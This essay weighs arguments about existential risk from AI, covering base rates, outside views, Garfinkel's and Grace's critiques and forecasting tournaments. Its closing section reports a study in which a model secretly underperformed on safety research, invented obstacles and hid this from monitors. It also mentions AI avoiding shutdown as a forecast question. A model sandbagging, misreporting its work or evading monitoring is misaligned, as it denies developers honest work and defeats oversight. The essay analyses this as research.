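Even if nobody can produce a trustworthy number, there may still be reason to worry. Most of the argument over whether to worry has taken place on blogs. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that academic journals have rarely examined scepticism about the danger rigorously.

Cowen, an economist, recommends "radical agnosticism". He argues that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and that nobody can foresee what AI will do. He concludes that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely, and that people should go ahead with AI as they did with fire. He still supports AI safety work and has funded some.

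Alexander calls the step from "nobody can predict this" to "it will be fine" the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. Suppose astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. If someone listed a hundred things the aliens might want, and only one was to kill everyone, the chance of that wouldn't therefore be 1%, because the items may not be equally likely. Many different sequences of events could also lead to extinction, and each could be improbable even if extinction overall was not.

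Alexander's own rule for ignorance, that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%, has a related weakness. The rule would give 50% each to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will take control and leave people alive" and "people will stay in charge", for a total of 150%. He doesn't use it for AI, where he puts the risk of extinction at 33% after thinking about the particulars. But ignorance is no better as evidence of a high risk than of a low one.

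Cowen's better argument for going ahead is that the world will change radically with or without AI, and that AI might help with other dangers. This is a reason to compare the risks of different courses, whether the risk from AI is large or small. But unpredictability is not reassuring in itself. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* compares it to finding that none of a company's security engineers understand the system they are supposed to protect.

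In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price draws on safety engineering to argue that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he suggests that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. Like Bostrom's point about the empty cave, this is advice about caution and doesn't estimate the danger.

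Price's limit makes the choice of reference class less important for some decisions. Freitas-Groff's lowest prior, 1 in 10,000, is a thousand times that limit, so by that standard even the most reassuring way of combining the classes would leave AI worth taking seriously. But many speculative dangers would also exceed such a low limit, and Narayanan and Kapoor worry that multiplying huge stakes by invented probabilities could justify almost any policy. Their worry applies most strongly to drastic measures such as halting AI development. Price's rule is easier to accept for research and monitoring, which cost far less if the danger turns out not to exist.

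## How far should base rates count against detailed arguments about AI?

Freitas-Groff's priors run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Under Bayes' rule, how far other arguments should move such a prior depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if AI were going to kill everyone than if it weren't. Multiplying the prior odds by that ratio gives the new odds. With a prior of 1%, evidence that is ten times as likely in the dangerous case raises the probability to about 9%, while evidence that is twice as likely raises it to about 2%.

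Treating an argument as evidence in this way is hard because the multiplier depends on how often people would produce an equally persuasive argument about a technology that was safe. If clever people can do that for almost any powerful invention, the multiplier is close to 1 and the estimate should stay near the base rate. The multiplier is larger if such arguments about safe technologies usually fail under criticism. Nobody has measured that frequency, so people who accept the same prior and have read the same arguments can still reach very different estimates.

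### When the outside view works

Kahneman and Dan Lovallo set out the two views in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), a paper on how people and organisations take risks. The outside view often does better because it accounts for risks that planners overlook. Planners imagine the steps to completion, and each step looks likely to succeed. But if ten independent steps each have a 95% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is only 60%. Planners also can't list every illness, resignation or change of policy that might delay them. The record of similar projects includes their effects, just as humanity's survival time reflects hazards that nobody has thought of.

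This bias could distort a forecast about AI in either direction. A detailed story of an AI takeover may need many things to go right for the AI, which makes that particular story less likely than it sounds. The same may be true of a plan for building safe AI.

The evidence for the outside view comes mostly from cases that closely resemble earlier ones, such as a committee writing a textbook as other committees have done. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the outside view would work much better for AI takeoff if there had been many earlier takeoffs. He recalls being told that people had to use the outside view because nobody had ever seen AI take off, and he calls this reasoning exactly backwards.

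He once urged people to use the outside view far more, but came to think the term did more harm than good, because people were applying it to trend extrapolation, deference to experts, averages of several methods, and the feeling that a claim sounds too much like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. The other uses gain undeserved credibility from the term's good reputation. For example, a forecaster who suspects a bias towards short timelines might lengthen her estimate by whatever amount feels right and call that the outside view, without consulting any record of past cases.

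Kokotajlo wants people to say which of these methods they are using, but he doesn't reject any of them, even the one based on weirdness. He also separates reference classes from analogies, which have fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, most of the classes forecasters have proposed for AI are analogies. We may still learn something about AI from mammoths and recalled cars, but the success of outside views in predicting how late a project will be is little reason to trust these analogies.

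### Garfinkel's doubts about the classic arguments

A detailed argument may have weaknesses that give reason to doubt it, apart from a low base rate. In his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who later led the Centre for the Governance of AI, said that most arguments for a civilisation-ending AI accident relied on fuzzy concepts, such as "optimization power", and on toy cases. In the best-known case, a factory owner tells a superintelligent machine to maximise paperclip production, and it turns all the world's resources into paperclips.

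Garfinkel thought such cases had some force, but he had trouble matching them to the way people build AI. In the story, one system leaps far ahead of all the others and someone then gives it a goal. In machine learning, developers usually choose a goal or a source of feedback first, and the system becomes more capable as it trains. The story also assumes that human preferences are too subtle for a machine to learn because nobody can state them precisely, but machines have learned to recognise faces even though nobody can state precisely how to do it. This is a good answer to the fear that AI will misunderstand what people want, though a weaker one to the fear that it will understand and pursue something else.

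Howie Lempel interviewed Ben Garfinkel on the 80,000 Hours podcast in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Garfinkel afterwards took readers' questions in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, where he described a cleaning robot trained only to minimise dust. Its designers would see their mistake in simulation, probably before the robot had learned to work a doorknob and certainly before it could take over the world. He argued that a catastrophe would require training methods that looked promising to produce murderous systems, and people to miss the problem until it was too late, and he doubted both. He expected failed or harmless attempts at deception to come first, but said this depended on gradual progress and that a sudden leap would be more dangerous.

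Garfinkel used past technologies to ask whether anyone at the time could have improved their long-term effects, while Freitas-Groff asked how often inventions cause extinction. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well could probably have done little that would still matter today. So even if AI turns out to be as important as the steam engine, it doesn't follow that people can usefully steer it now.

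By 2023 Garfinkel was distinguishing AI more sharply from the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, he said that farming and industry had spread partly because societies that adopted them could outcompete the rest, which left little room for choice. He also said that neither had threatened a sudden catastrophe from machines escaping control. If that is right, the earlier revolutions are a better guide to how AI might affect jobs and political institutions than to whether it might kill everyone.

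In 2020 Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at 0.1% to 1%, 10 to 100 times lower than Ord's estimate. He still called it "more than high enough to justify a lot of work and concern". In his 2018 talk, he had also argued for working on AI risk because fewer than a hundred people were then doing so with the very long term in mind. He thought no cause offered high assurance of improving the distant future, although it was easier to set a minimum probability that work on nuclear war or pandemics would be useful.

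### One forecaster's record

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone except perhaps Bostrom to develop the case for AI risk, has said that misaligned AI is almost certain to kill everyone. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) compares this forecast with some of his earlier ones. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

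In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team using a few deep insights and little computing power to build an AI that could rewrite itself and soon transform the world. When pressed on the speed, he suggested that economic output might rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. AI has since advanced by using enormous amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side better.

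Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked these examples. He later conceded that he hadn't properly weighed them against Yudkowsky's long experience with the subject. A critic replied that anyone who develops new ideas will have a mixed record, and that many people have cleaner records only because they never made a big claim. Garfinkel answered that an original thinker can still be a poor judge of probabilities, and that the difference between a 5% risk and a 99% risk matters a great deal.

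Both points seem right. Yudkowsky's record is a reason to discount his near-certainty, but it can't show that his arguments are wrong. It also has little bearing on the estimates of people who became concerned for other reasons. Garfinkel himself said that many other experts were very worried and that the danger deserved extremely serious attention.

### Would the argument also condemn corporations?

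Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, examined the detailed case step by step. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, summarises the argument she is attacking as follows:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed.
2. The future those systems want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
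3. Such systems would be able to take control of the future, either quickly or by gradually gathering power.

Grace finds gaps in every step. A system might be good at making a company profitable without looking for strange new ways to do it, such as manipulating everyone's brains. Small differences between its values and human ones might not be disastrous, since people's values also differ from each other's. And humans owe their power less to individual intelligence than to the knowledge they share and accumulate. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, so we shouldn't expect a machine somewhat cleverer than one person to match it alone. But Grace's best guess is that AI would be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating.

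She then applies the whole argument to corporations. Competition rewards corporations that pursue goals effectively. Nobody knows how to give a corporation a goal that fully matches human welfare, and one that pursued only revenue might serve its owners well until it was powerful enough to do great harm. Large corporations can also do far more than any individual. By the same three steps, we should expect corporations to take control of the future and ruin it. Corporations cause real problems, but people don't generally expect them to end the world.

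Grace admits that a few parts of the argument, such as those about machine learning, don't apply to corporations, but she doesn't think they are essential. Perhaps corporations are safer because they consist of people, or because they aren't clever or coherent enough to be a threat. If so, she says, the argument about AI has to mention that difference, because without it the argument would wrongly imply that corporations are a threat too.

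Defenders of the argument reply that a corporation has no clear way of becoming more powerful than the rest of humanity, because it employs only a small share of the world's people. Its employees also partly share everyone else's values and are hard to coordinate. AI developers, however, have strong incentives to keep building more capable systems. The first AI cleverer than a person may be no more dangerous than a large company, but on this view people will keep going until they build one that could overpower all of humanity.

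This repairs the argument but makes it depend much more on the third step. AI would have to surpass the combined power of people, their institutions and any other AI on their side. A modern soldier is far better armed than an ancient one but still can't seize a country alone, because other soldiers have modern weapons too. Much therefore depends on whether AI systems would cooperate against people, or whether people could use some of them to keep the rest in check.

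No corporation has ever been able to overpower humanity, so the record of corporations is weak evidence of what an AI with that ability would do. It is better evidence about the period before an AI gains that ability, because it shows that powerful organisations with imperfect goals can exist for centuries without destroying everyone, at least while laws, rivals and their own employees can restrain them. Used this way, a reference class lets us check whether an argument's premises would have given the right answer in a case where the answer is known, but it doesn't give us a probability.

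Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether long discussion can settle such disagreements. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, 2023). The participants were 80 experts, some of them in AI, and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. They made forecasts alone, discussed them within their own group, then worked in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning.

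| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. Months of discussion did little to reduce the disagreement between the two groups. Many of the experts had links to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, so they weren't typical of AI researchers.

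In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, most of them superforecasters. After eight weeks, the worried group's median forecast for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The study counted unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the groups.

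Both groups used something like a base rate. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group started from what happened to large animals when a more intelligent species arrived. Telling them all to take the outside view would not have resolved their disagreement. Their forecasts were much closer for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing in that time, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon things might go wrong.

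In 2025 the institute scored the tournament's short-term forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. But across all the subjects scored, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who did well on the short-term questions were not consistently more or less worried about extinction.

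Forecasters who underestimated the pace of AI should conclude that it could become dangerous sooner than they thought, but their mistake is little evidence about what a dangerous AI would do. Suppose a superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38% because she saw a 20% chance that AI would become powerful enough to kill everyone by 2100, and a 1.9% chance that it would do so if it became that powerful. Even if she became certain that such AI was coming, her estimate would rise only to 1.9%, still below the experts' 3%. To go higher, she would have to change her mind about how powerful AI would behave, and AI's performance in a mathematics competition gives her little reason to do that.

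### Evidence from recent models

Studies of how AI models behave bear more directly on that second number, and two from 2026 offer evidence that Garfinkel and Grace didn't have. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut misbehaviour to about zero on a test where the models faced fictional dilemmas themselves, even though that is quite different from giving advice. The result supports Grace's suggestion that AI could learn values close enough to human ones. But models trained directly on cases like those in the test improved on the test and not on separate audits, so a good score can be misleading.

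OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) is less encouraging. Staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles during some safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks. It completed about 16% of the graded items when the tasks were described as research into making AI more capable, but only about 10% when described as safety research. An earlier model had shown almost no gap.

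The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, which included teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases, but the model hid what it was doing. This is far from trying to seize power, but it shows that a capable model can secretly work against its developers' wishes.

Garfinkel had expected people to catch deception while it was still fairly harmless, and in this case they did. But OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed it, the gap grew during training, and the company could not find the exact cause. His low estimate depends on people continuing to notice such problems as models become more capable. This case makes that look less certain than it did in 2020.
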